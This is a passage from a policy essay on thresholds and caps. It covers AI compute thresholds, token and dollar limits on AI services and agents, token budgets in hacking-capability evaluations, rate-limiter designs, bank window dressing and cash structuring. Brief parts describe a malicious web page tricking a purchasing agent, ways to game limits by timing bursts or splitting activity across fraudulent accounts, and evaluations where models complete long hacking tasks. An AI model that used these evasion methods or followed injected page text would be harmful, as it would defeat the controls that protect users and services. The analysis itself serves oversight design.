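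That argument depends on what the regulator is trying to prevent. Under the EU Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities, a model can stop qualifying because others have improved. But a model that can give a novice enough help to make a biological weapon remains dangerous however many better models exist. For a danger like this, an old model is a false alarm only if people have tested it and found that it lacks the ability, or if society has become better at withstanding the attack.

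### What the critics and defenders are arguing about

Critics often complain both that compute rules catch some low-risk models and that they miss some high-risk ones. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, argue that this will always be the case. Their evidence is mostly about efficient new designs, which supports the claim that the rules miss high-risk models. Older models that remain above the threshold are better evidence that the rules catch low-risk ones.

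Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) is an early statement of the case. According to Ansari's summary, Hooker argued that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Even the low estimates of algorithmic progress strongly support the first claim. The comparison between Llama and DeepSeek's model supports the second, but only for capability and only between models of different ages.

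Meyers and colleagues wrote for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. They presume that European lawmakers accepted some false alarms to avoid misses, and suggest that concern about competitiveness has since made policymakers more worried about false alarms. They think the threshold was a useful way to get the law started and expect it to matter less as officials gain experience.

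In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an outside study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They still defend training compute as the best available proxy before a model's release, because the alternatives do worse on a regulator's other needs, such as early measurement and outside verification.

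One defence of compute thresholds is that compute and capability correlate across large differences in compute. Epoch AI tested a method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models whose true compute was known, from about 7 × 10²³ to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is quite close over a roughly 50-fold range. But Epoch fitted the relation to models of similar efficiency and did not use it for reasoning models because those might follow a different pattern. The test therefore supports the defence for models built in similar ways at about the same time, but it does not show that a threshold chosen in 2023 still works in 2026.

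Both sides can be right because they are comparing different models. Suppose efficiency varies by up to a factor of 10 between developers. A model with 1,000 times the compute of another still has at least 100 times the effective compute, so it is almost certainly more capable. If it has only three times the compute, either model could be ahead. Training compute can separate a student's project from a frontier model, but it is a poor way to rank models close to the cutoff, where the ranking decides which models have legal duties.

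Another defence is that the most capable models still take the most compute. GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample, while GPT-6 suggests that developers return to larger runs once they have the chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. This gives some reason to expect new capabilities to come first from companies with large clusters. It is weaker evidence that the models themselves will take the most compute to train, because a company can experiment on a large cluster and then release a fairly small model.

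Defenders also say that a first filter can be rough. This is a good answer to false alarms if developers can clear a harmless model quickly and cheaply. It is not a good answer to misses, because the models that the filter misses never reach the closer review. Europe's power to designate models below the threshold helps only if officials learn about those models some other way.

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. By mid-2025 the European threshold covered more than 20, so a higher cutoff would have come closer to their aim. But that cutoff would still have missed DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, which used less compute than any of the 33 models on Epoch's list.

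## Limits on tokens and requests

Companies that run AI models limit how much people can use them by setting caps in tokens, requests or dollars, whereas training-compute thresholds do not limit the use of a finished model. Tokens are words or parts of words, and Anthropic's *Pricing* puts the average English token at about four characters or three-quarters of a word. A cap of 100,000 tokens therefore covers roughly 75,000 words.

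### What the caps protect against

Per-minute caps mainly prevent overload. OpenAI limits both requests and tokens, per minute and per day, and customers must stop at whichever limit they reach first. It says it does this because an attacker could flood the service, one heavy user could slow it down for everyone else, and total demand could exceed what the servers can handle. It also advises customers using more than 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, because a sudden jump can cause trouble even when the total is under the cap.

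Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists similar caps per minute and adds a monthly one in dollars. On the lowest standard tier, a customer can generate 100,000 output tokens a minute with Claude Fable 5.1 and spend $500 a month. Output from that model costs $50 per million tokens:

100,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $5 per minute

$500 / $5 = 100 minutes

A customer who used the full per-minute cap would exhaust the monthly allowance in 100 minutes. The per-minute cap protects the servers, while the monthly cap limits the bill and the harm a fraudster can do with a new account. Both caps apply to a whole organisation, so someone who opens several accounts gets several allowances.

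| Cap | Main harm it guards against |
|---|---|
| Requests or tokens per minute | Overloaded servers |
| Requests or tokens per day | Misuse at scale, such as mass-produced spam |
| Tokens per task | An agent working too long before a person looks |
| Dollars per month | An unexpected bill, or fraud |
| Dollars per agent session | An unattended agent that keeps spending |

Requests are the crudest of these units because one request can produce a one-word answer or a text as long as a novel. Sample code in Anthropic's *Task budgets* allows up to 128,000 output tokens, about 96,000 words, in a single request. OpenAI tells customers who run short of requests to put several tasks into each one.

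The per-task and per-session caps apply to *agents*, models that work through a task on their own, using tools such as web search. Under a task budget, the model receives a countdown of its remaining tokens and uses it to adjust its work, but it can exceed the budget. A separate hard limit applies only to individual requests, and a task can take many requests.

Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates an enforced dollar cap. An agent researching a market had a limit of 10 cents but stopped at 12, because the system checks the total only between requests. The agent kept its files, and when Avilla raised the cap to $5, it resumed and finished the job for $1.83.

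### When the token changes size

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens, and a new one can split the same text into more tokens. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7 and warned that the same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. The programmer Simon Willison measured a larger increase on one long prompt, from 5,039 tokens to 7,335, according to *Opus 4.7 tokenizer hikes tokens 1.46x, costs 40% more*. Token counts for PDF files rose by only 8%.

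If r is the ratio of new tokens to old ones, a cap of c new tokens holds as much text as c / r old ones. For a cap of 2 million tokens a minute:

| Ratio (r) | Equivalent in old tokens | Loss of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.00 million | None |
| 1.35 | 1.48 million | 26% |
| 1.46 | 1.37 million | 31% |

As in a stock split, the change happened on a known date and the caps stayed the same, but the tokenizer's ratio differs for each kind of text. Multiplying every cap by 1.35 would fully compensate some customers and give others more room than before. Anthropic raised its rate limits "to make up for it", according to Boris Cherny, the creator of its coding tool, quoted by Tunguz. Caps that customers had written into their own software did not adjust automatically.

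Dollar caps tightened too, because the price per token did not change. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville looked at customers who had moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Their costs rose by 12% to 27%, except on short prompts. These increases reflect both the change of unit and a change in the model's behaviour, since Opus 4.7 also reasons at greater length on its higher settings.

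Two caps can also count different numbers of tokens for the same work. An agent's software usually resends the whole conversation with every request. In Anthropic's example of three requests, the software sends 20,820 tokens and the model writes 15,000, for a total of 35,820. The task budget counts each piece of text only once, so it records 19,000, and the gap widens as the conversation grows.

Anthropic's caps on input tokens also exclude cached text, which the system has recently processed and stored. If 80% of a customer's input is cached, a cap of 2 million tokens a minute lets through 10 million. This exclusion makes sense for controlling load, because rereading stored text takes much less work, but it makes less sense for limiting misuse, because the model still uses all 10 million tokens.

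### More work under the same cap

Falling prices push token caps and dollar caps in opposite directions. The table shows what $500 buys in output from Anthropic's Opus models.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens for $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | $75 | 6.7 million |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 | $25 | 20 million |
| Opus 5.5 | $20 | 25 million |

A $500 cap allows 25 million output tokens with Opus 5.5, 3.75 times as many as with Opus 4. A cap of 10 million output tokens used to limit the bill to $750 and now limits it to $200. The token cap has therefore become stricter than it needs to be to prevent a large bill, while the dollar cap has become looser as a limit on how much spam or malicious code someone can produce. The new tokenizer may offset part of this loosening. eesel AI's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing* reports that Fable 5.1 still uses that tokenizer, and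 if Opus 5.5 does too, its 25 million tokens may hold only as much text as 18.5 million old ones.

Better models also do more with each token, and this effect can be far larger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured it in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* using hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI caps every model at 2.5 million tokens per task and works out the task length, in expert time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

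For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected users in April 2026, solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt under the same cap. Eight hours is 480 minutes:

480 / 16 = 30

In about seven months, the amount of work that fit under the cap grew at least 30-fold. AISI's earlier trend, a doubling every 4.7 months, would have produced less than a threefold increase. The 30-fold estimate is rough because it depends on only six long tasks, for which AISI has few human timings. But even a tenfold increase would be a large change in how much work the same cap allows.

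Suppose a company had set the 2.5 million token cap to limit how much expert hacking one user could get done. Under the formula c = H/k, the cap would now be about 83,000 tokens. That would also stop a great deal of harmless work, because the same cap applies to users who are debugging a website or summarising a contract. A company that keeps lowering the cap to contain hackers will soon lose its ordinary customers.

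A dollar cap loosens through price and capability together. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from freelance projects, the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. If both models use the same number of tokens per project, each dollar completes nearly three times as many:

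(41.3 / 17.9) × (50 / 40) ≈ 2.9

### Safety tests on a token budget

Developers and governments test whether models can do dangerous things, and these tests have token caps too, mainly to keep them affordable. A low score can then mean that the model lacks the ability or that it ran out of tokens.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, describes how AISI and Irregular, a security company, tried to separate the two explanations on private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each a single step by the agent. AISI also gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep going. Models from before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets than newer ones did. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

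Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings:

(30 − 5) / 4.6 ≈ 5.4 points per doubling

A regulator who saw only the 5% could reasonably conclude that the model was not much of a threat.

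The effect depends heavily on the kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger budgets than usual on five public benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times under each condition. The gains below are averages.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
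|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the software tests rose little, partly because the usual token budgets for those tests were already large. On medical advice, more tokens hardly helped. On AISI's hacking tasks, which McFadyen and colleagues also analysed, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

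One likely reason is feedback. When the researchers told the models whether each answer to Humanity's Last Exam was right, repeated attempts raised scores by 25.2 points, compared with 9.3 without that information. A hacker gets this feedback from the attempt itself, because a break-in either works or fails. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen has to wait for the result of an experiment, so a small token budget probably understates the danger less for pathogens than for hacking.

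AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that a fixed token budget runs out first on the longest tasks. An agent uses millions of tokens on work that takes an expert an hour, and billions on work that takes a week. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of hacking task the best current models could complete from about 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper.

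A finding that a model cannot do a task within N tokens is reassuring only while attackers cannot afford more tokens, and many larger budgets are already affordable. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* discusses an estimate of $12,500 for an attempt of 100 million tokens with Mythos Preview. That estimate priced every token as output. AISI later reported about $85 for an attempt of that size with other models. Much of the difference comes from cached text, which costs $0.50 per million tokens on several Opus models, or $50 for 100 million.

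Cheaper tokens shorten the life of such a finding further. Suppose the model in AISI's example becomes 3.75 times cheaper to run, the same fall as between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5. The money that once bought 2 million tokens now buys 7.5 million, which is 1.9 doublings:

5% + (1.9 × 5.4) ≈ 15%

The chance of success has tripled, although neither the model nor the attacker's budget has changed. This applies best to models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run on newer and cheaper hardware. Anthropic still charges the 2025 price for Opus 4, so customers saved money by moving to a newer model, which is usually also more capable.

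AISI keeps the 2.5 million token cap for tracking trends, because without it the newest models solve so much that their limits can't be measured. A fixed budget works well for comparing models, although a change of tokenizer can shrink it by a quarter. It is unsuitable for deciding that a model is safe to release, because testers then need to know whether success is still rising when the tokens run out.

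### Agents that can buy things

An agent with a credit card can do harm using very few tokens. It can order a $5,000 laptop in a few hundred tokens, which cost about a cent. The $5,000 would not count toward Avilla's cap, which covers only the cost of running the model.

Payment systems therefore limit the purchases themselves. VentureBeat describes a Visa system that lets a customer set spending limits and permitted types of shop, for instance to have an agent book a flight to Cancún for under $500. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for payments by agents, lets a customer sign conditions in advance when nobody will be there to approve the purchase. Eco says these can include a budget, permitted sellers, a price range, dates and rules for repeat purchases. Ordinary software checks the conditions before any payment, because the standard treats the agent as a possible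 attacker. Checking beforehand matters more here than with a token cap, which can overrun by two cents, because a single purchase over the limit may be the whole loss.

A spending limit still misses some harms, such as a $450 ticket bought for the wrong day within a $500 budget. A limit on the number of actions, such as searches, messages and purchases, would not catch that mistake either, because most actions are harmless. Cosmic summarises a study by Anthropic in which 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a cap of 100 actions would allow fewer than one irreversible action on average, but a faulty agent could take 100 irreversible actions before reaching the cap.

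A cap on irreversible actions tracks the harm most closely. Sample code in Agentic Portal's *A2A Extension for AP2* includes one version, which lets a customer looking for red shoes require that the purchase be refundable. But it is hard to decide which actions to count. A seller may promise refunds and then refuse them, and many refundable purchases can together leave an account empty for weeks.

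Suppose an agent has four caps: 1 million tokens, $500 of purchases, 100 actions, and no irreversible action without a person's approval.

| What the agent does | Tokens | Money | Actions | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads web pages all night and buys nothing | Stops it | Misses | Stops it | Misses |
| Orders a $2,000 non-refundable ticket | Misses | Stops it | Misses | Stops it |
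| Orders a $450 non-refundable ticket for the wrong day | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops it |
| Orders 60 refundable shirts at $40 each | Misses | Stops it after 12 | Misses | Misses |
| Sends the customer's home address to a fake shop | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops it only if disclosures count |

No single cap stops all five, and the most precise one depends on someone classifying each action correctly. That dependence is the best argument for keeping crude caps as a backstop. A malicious web page might trick an agent into describing a purchase as refundable, but it can't change the count of tokens used or dollars spent. Crude caps also limit the damage from failures that nobody thought to list. They are easy to combine. For example, Docker's *Budget* feature can stop an agent at a set amount of money, tokens or time, whichever comes first.

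False alarms do little harm if the cap only pauses the work, as Avilla's did. But a backstop has to be fairly close to normal use. A cap as high as Merrill Lynch's share limits would stop almost nothing, and if a cap interrupted every job, people would get used to raising it without looking. Avilla's second cap of $5 was a little under three times the cost of the finished job. That left room for a harder task but would still have stopped an agent that kept repeating a failed step until morning.

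## Gaming a limit by timing and splitting

Suppose a company allows each customer 100 requests a minute and restarts the count at the start of each minute. A customer sends 100 requests one second before noon and another 100 one second after. The company counts 100 in each minute, so the customer has obeyed the limit, but the servers have received 200 requests in about two seconds.

This customer gamed the cap by timing, which exploits the threshold's time window. Another might game it by *splitting*, dividing one activity among several transactions, accounts or companies so that each stays under the cutoff. Splitting exploits the choice of whose activity to add together. Both methods belong to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

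### Sliding windows and token buckets

A *fixed window* restarts the count at set times. It can let through twice its cap in a period as long as the window, because that period can include a restart.

A *sliding window* never restarts. When a request arrives, the server counts the requests it has accepted in the past 60 seconds and refuses the new one if there are already 100. No 60-second period can then contain more than 100. The server has to store the time of every recent request, however, which takes a lot of memory for a service with millions of customers. A common shortcut is to store only the totals for this minute and the last one, and to assume that last minute's requests were evenly spread. Suppose a customer sent 80 requests in the last minute and has sent 30 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three-quarters of the last minute still falls within the past 60 seconds, so the estimate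 is:

30 + (0.75 × 80) = 90

The shortcut prevents the two-second burst, but it can still let nearly 200 requests through in 60 seconds if all of the previous minute's requests came at the end of that minute.

The third method is a *token bucket*. Here "token" means a permit to send one request, not a piece of text. The bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits a second until it is full. Each request uses one permit, and the server refuses requests when the bucket is empty. At the start of any period of T seconds the bucket holds at most b permits, and it gains at most rT more during the period. The number of requests it lets through is therefore at most:

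b + rT

The server only has to store the number of permits left and the time of the last update. Anthropic's usage limits for its models refill continuously in this way.

The table compares the methods on the noon traffic, for a customer who has sent nothing in the previous few minutes.

| Method | Accepted out of 200 | Most possible in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 100 a minute | 200 | 200 |
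| Sliding window, 100 a minute | 100 | 100 |
| Token bucket, b = 100, refilled at 100 a minute | 103 | 200 |
| Token bucket, b = 20, refilled at 80 a minute | 22 | 100 |

The larger bucket stops the burst almost as well as the sliding window, but a customer who has been idle can use 100 saved permits and 100 new ones in the same minute. The smaller bucket avoids this because its saved and new permits add up to 100. It is also the only method here that would protect servers unable to handle 100 requests at once. But it limits a steady customer to 80 requests a minute and refuses most of any sudden batch, even a harmless one.

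For a harm that builds up slowly, such as spam, a fixed daily window may be good enough. A spammer can send two days' allowance around midnight but can't send any more over a month by doing so.

### Banks that shrink for the reporting date

Bank regulators have often measured banks on a single known date, which makes it easy for a bank to look safer on that date than it usually is. Suppose a bank has €50 billion of capital and €1,100 billion of exposures, roughly its loans, securities and other positions. Its leverage ratio, capital divided by exposures, is about 4.5%. If the bank cuts its exposures to €1,000 billion for the last four days of a 90-day quarter, it can report 5%. Bankers and regulators call this *window dressing*.

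Repos, which are loans secured on bonds or other securities, are among the easiest positions for a bank to cut because they often last only a day or so. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) cites research showing that repo volumes at EU banks fall by about 12.5% in the few days before the end of a quarter, and by 25% at year-end.

Their own study looks at capital rules for the world's most important banks, called global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). Regulators score each large bank on 13 indicators of its share of worldwide activity, mostly using year-end figures. A bank that scores 130 points or more must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk). The requirement rises by half a percentage point at 230, 330 and 430 points, and by a full point at 530. A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted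 assets needs another €5 billion of capital if its score rises from 229 to 230.

One indicator is the face value of the bank's privately traded derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. This indicator makes up 6.67% of the score. A bank with a tenth of the world total gets:

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.0667 ≈ 67 points

If the bank cuts its contracts by a fifth at year-end, its score falls by about 13 points, which may keep it below a cutoff.

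A fall in December does not prove window dressing, because trading slows over Christmas and several taxes and other rules also use year-end figures. To separate these causes, Naylor and colleagues used confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. These banks held about 97% of the world's privately traded derivatives. The researchers compared the 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a cutoff with the other 55, which were usually above a cutoff or further from one. Christmas affects both groups, but only the first had a strong reason to reduce its score slightly.

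Before the capital requirement took effect in 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5% at year-end compared with the quarters on either side. Afterwards the reduction stayed about the same at the 55 banks but grew to more than 20% in 2019 at the other 15. After adjusting for size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues put the extra reduction at 8 percentage points on average. They attribute around half of the total year-end fall to the rule, or about €30 trillion, which is 5% of global activity. A later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), gives a range of 3% to 5%.

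The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. In 2020 and 2021 the gap between the groups narrowed to about 5 points and was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because fewer of the 15 banks were still just below a cutoff. The published formula for window dressing also gives twice the ordinary percentage fall. If a bank has 100 in September, 90 in December and 100 in March, the formula gives 20%, not 10%. The researchers treat their results as ordinary percentages, but if they used the formula as printed, the rule's effect would be closer to €14 trillion. The result for repos was larger, at 13 points, but statistically much weaker. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, also found signs of window dressing.

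Window dressing affects how much capital banks hold. Research cited by Naylor and colleagues estimated that between 2014 and 2020 up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements because of year-end reductions, and that three avoided being classed as G-SIBs. The score measures a bank's share of the total, so when other banks shrink in December, a bank that does not shrink looks more important than it is.

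### Replacing the date with an average

In the leverage example, a daily average over the quarter gives exposures of:

(86 × 1,100 + 4 × 1,000) / 90 ≈ €1,096 billion

The reported ratio is then 4.56%, so shrinking for four days barely raises it. To report 5%, the bank would have to stay smaller for the whole quarter, which would actually reduce its exposure.

Differences between countries provide some evidence that using averages reduces gaming. EU banks could calculate their leverage ratio from quarter-end positions, while some other jurisdictions required daily averages. Research cited by Naylor and colleagues found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks in those jurisdictions did. In 2019 international regulators asked banks to publish daily averages for repos and similar trades alongside the quarter-end figures.

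The G-SIB score continued to use year-end figures. In *Global systemically important banks* (2024), the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, called window dressing "unacceptable" and proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the reporting year. It published its final amendments on 16 October 2026 (Basel Committee, 2026).

The US Federal Reserve has its own version of the score. Its *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), proposed in March, would require American G-SIBs to report daily averages for items that are easy to adjust, such as derivatives. Monthly values would be enough for items that are harder to calculate or adjust, such as claims on borrowers abroad. The Fed's vice chair for supervision said on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expected to complete the rule shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and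 GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

Banks object mainly to the cost of daily averages and to what they would include. The Canadian banks' trade association (CBA, 2024) complained to the Basel Committee about the number of new figures, particularly daily averages. In *ISDA SIFMA IIF Respond to 2026 US G SIB Surcharge Proposal*, three financial trade groups ask for monthly values for derivatives. Banks periodically cancel contracts that offset one another, and the groups say that daily averages would overstate the total by including temporary build-ups between these rounds. Their point is reasonable if the cancelled contracts carried little risk. But if the monthly values came from known dates, banks could schedule the cancellations just before each one. The complaint about cost is weak for derivatives, because large American banks already have to keep or report daily data on them.

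The Federal Reserve would also make each step smaller. It has noticed that scores tend to cluster near the top of a band, especially at year-end. Under one of its two scoring methods, a bank's capital requirement now rises by 0.5 percentage points for every 100 points of score. The proposal would change this to 0.1 percentage points for every 20 points. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, crossing a cutoff would then require $1 billion of extra capital instead of $5 billion.

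Smaller steps remove the strong temptation just above or below a cutoff but give every bank a weak one. Suppose a bank can take 13 points off its score and is equally likely to be anywhere within a band. The average saving is the same under both systems:

Wide bands: 13/100 × 0.5 = 0.065 percentage points

Narrow bands: 13/20 × 0.1 = 0.065 percentage points

The narrow bands therefore make gaming less concentrated without reducing its average profit, so regulators still need the averages. The proposal may also leave room for gaming at the bottom of the scale. Large banks that are not yet G-SIBs would use the average of four quarter-end values, because the Fed thinks they have less reason to adjust those values. That is probably true of most of them, but a bank with a score of about 130 would know all four dates in advance and has a great deal to gain by staying below the G-SIB threshold.

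### Splitting a cash deposit

An *aggregation rule* is meant to stop customers from avoiding the $10,000 cash report by making several smaller deposits. If a bank knows that several cash deposits are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day, it must treat them as a single transaction. For example, $6,000 deposited at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon would count as one $11,000 deposit.

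Like any limit with a fixed window, the rule can be avoided by spreading deposits across windows. A customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday triggers no report, because the count restarts overnight. The rule also depends on what the bank knows, and unconnected banks do not normally combine their records.

Congress dealt with these gaps by making it a separate federal crime to break up cash transactions in order to avoid the report. This offence, called *structuring*, applies even if the person earned the money honestly, and it carries up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The two $9,000 deposits are legal if a shop took in that much on each day, but not if the owner had $18,000 on Monday and held half of it back to avoid the report.

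Courts have had to decide what a customer must know to be guilty of structuring. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler, bought cheques for less than $10,000 each at several banks to pay a casino debt. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person knew about the reporting requirement and meant to avoid it.

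### One campaign with thousands of accounts

AI companies face the same problem when they limit each account separately. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using its Claude models without permission to train their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures for each developer are consistent with the total:

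| Developer | Exchanges (at least) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Total | 16.55 million |

This comes to about 690 exchanges per account, which many honest customers could reach in ordinary work. In the formula from the share example, a cutoff c permits harm of k × c. If one person controls n accounts and each has its own cutoff, the permitted harm becomes:

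harm = n × k × c

Lowering the per-account limit, c, works poorly when the number of accounts, n, is 24,000. To hold the whole campaign to 1 million exchanges, Anthropic would have had to cut off each account after about 42 exchanges, which would have made the service useless to most paying customers. Reducing n is better, either by making accounts harder to open or by recognising which ones belong together.

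Anthropic says it looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Requests that might look harmless individually did not look harmless when tens of thousands of similar ones came from connected accounts. The company also strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which some genuine students and researchers will find a nuisance.

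These are Anthropic's own findings about companies that compete with it, and it uses them to argue for export controls. The number of accounts also depends on how well Anthropic separated the campaigns from other traffic. Anthropic says one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

### Measuring the cluster below a cutoff

People who game a cutoff tend to end up just below it, so gaming often produces an excess of cases there. *Bunching analysis* estimates that excess by comparing the actual number of cases with the number expected without the rule. To estimate the expected number, the analyst fits a smooth curve to the data on both sides of the cutoff, leaving out the range near it.

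Suppose a bank sorts a month's cash deposits by size. These numbers are invented.

| Size of deposit | Expected | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,001 to $8,000 | 600 | 605 | +5 |
| $8,001 to $9,000 | 500 | 495 | −5 |
| $9,001 to $10,000 | 400 | 640 | +240 |
| $10,001 to $11,000 | 300 | 150 | −150 |
| $11,001 to $12,000 | 200 | 140 | −60 |
| $12,001 to $13,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

There are 240 more deposits than expected just below the cutoff and 210 fewer just above it. The numbers can differ because a customer who splits a large deposit turns one transaction into two or more. The excess below the cutoff is very unlikely to be due to chance. If deposits arrive independently, a count of about 400 typically varies by around 20 (the square root of 400), and 240 is 12 times that.

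But even if every extra deposit is an attempt to avoid the report, 400 of the 640 are innocent:

240 / 640 = 37.5%

A bank that accused everyone in this group would be wrong about most of them. Bunching shows that people are probably responding to something, and a bank can use it to decide where to look, but not to identify who is responding.

Deposits may also bunch at or just below $10,000 for reasons unrelated to the report. $10,000 is a round number, and a deposit of exactly that amount isn't reported. An insurer may cover only $10,000 of cash kept in a shop, so the owner goes to the bank whenever the till gets close to that amount. The smooth line also depends partly on judgement. If a curve gave 450 expected deposits instead of 400, the excess would shrink from 240 to 190.

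The best way to check whether a cutoff causes a cluster is to look at a place or time without that cutoff. If Congress raises the reporting level to $30,000, a cluster caused by the reporting rule should move to just below the new figure, whereas one caused by insurance should stay where it is. Naylor and colleagues used the same reasoning to compare banks before and after 2016. They also found that banks just above a cutoff shrank less than banks just below one, possibly because supervisors can move a bank back into the higher band, so dropping slightly below the cutoff may gain it nothing.

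Bunching analysis needs many cases and complete data. If 4 deposits are expected and 6 occur, the excess is well within normal variation, so the method can show little about a few dozen large AI models near a compute threshold. The government receives cash reports only for transactions above the cutoff, so those reports cannot show a cluster below it. Each bank has complete data, but only on its own customers.

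### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Complexity | Privacy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | Needs the time of each event, or an estimate | Longer records of each person | More, unless the cutoff rises too |
| Average over a period | Needs daily or monthly figures | Little effect when it covers only company totals | Brief, harmless peaks raise the result |
| Unannounced date | Needs records for every day | Little effect when it covers only company totals | One unusual day can decide the result |
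| Aggregation across accounts or affiliates | Someone must work out who belongs together | Needs identity, ownership or payment data | Unconnected people can look connected |
| Purpose test | Needs an investigation of each case | May expose messages and financial records | Innocent behaviour can look planned |

A computer can easily count requests over a rolling window, but a rolling window can be burdensome when every alarm produces paperwork. If banks had to report cash deposits totaling more than $10,000 over any seven days, they would catch the split $18,000, but they would also have to report a café that deposits $2,000 a day, six days a week. Raising the weekly cutoff to $50,000 would exempt the café, but the split deposit would go unreported again.

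Brief window dressing is unlikely to work when the measurement date is unannounced. If the regulator waits until the quarter has ended and then picks one of its 90 days at random, a bank that shrank for four of them has only a 4.4% chance of benefiting. The bank still has to keep figures for all 90 days, so this method saves it little work compared with a daily average, although auditors have only one day to check. A daily average is usually better when the records already exist, because the result does not depend on which day is picked. Random dates make more sense when each measurement takes a lot of work.

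Aggregation deals with splitting most directly. The American state AI laws use it when they count a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. Companies usually have ownership records, but online accounts often do not, and then even an accurate detector can harm many honest customers. Suppose a service has 1 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to a coordinated campaign. A detector finds 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

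Correct flags: 24,000 × 0.95 = 22,800

False alarms: 976,000 × 0.01 = 9,760

Three in ten flagged accounts would belong to honest customers, perhaps people who share an office network or a company card. The service can reduce the harm to them by asking for proof of identity before it closes an account, but it then has to collect and protect more personal data. A rule can sometimes avoid having to decide what to count together by using a ratio that splitting does not change, such as performance density in the 2023 chip export rule.

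A purpose test can cover methods of evasion that nobody foresaw, and odd numbers alone don't make an honest person guilty. But enforcement can begin long before anyone proves a purpose. For years the US tax agency seized money from bank accounts because of a pattern of deposits under $10,000, often without charging the owner with a crime. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these cases and found that about nine in ten involved money from legal sources, much of it belonging to small businesses. Congress restricted the practice in 2019, and the agency can now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner split it to hide another crime.

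## Choosing the quantity a threshold is written in

Daily averages and aggregation rules make it harder to game a count, but they don't help if the rule counts the wrong thing.

### Six properties of a good proxy

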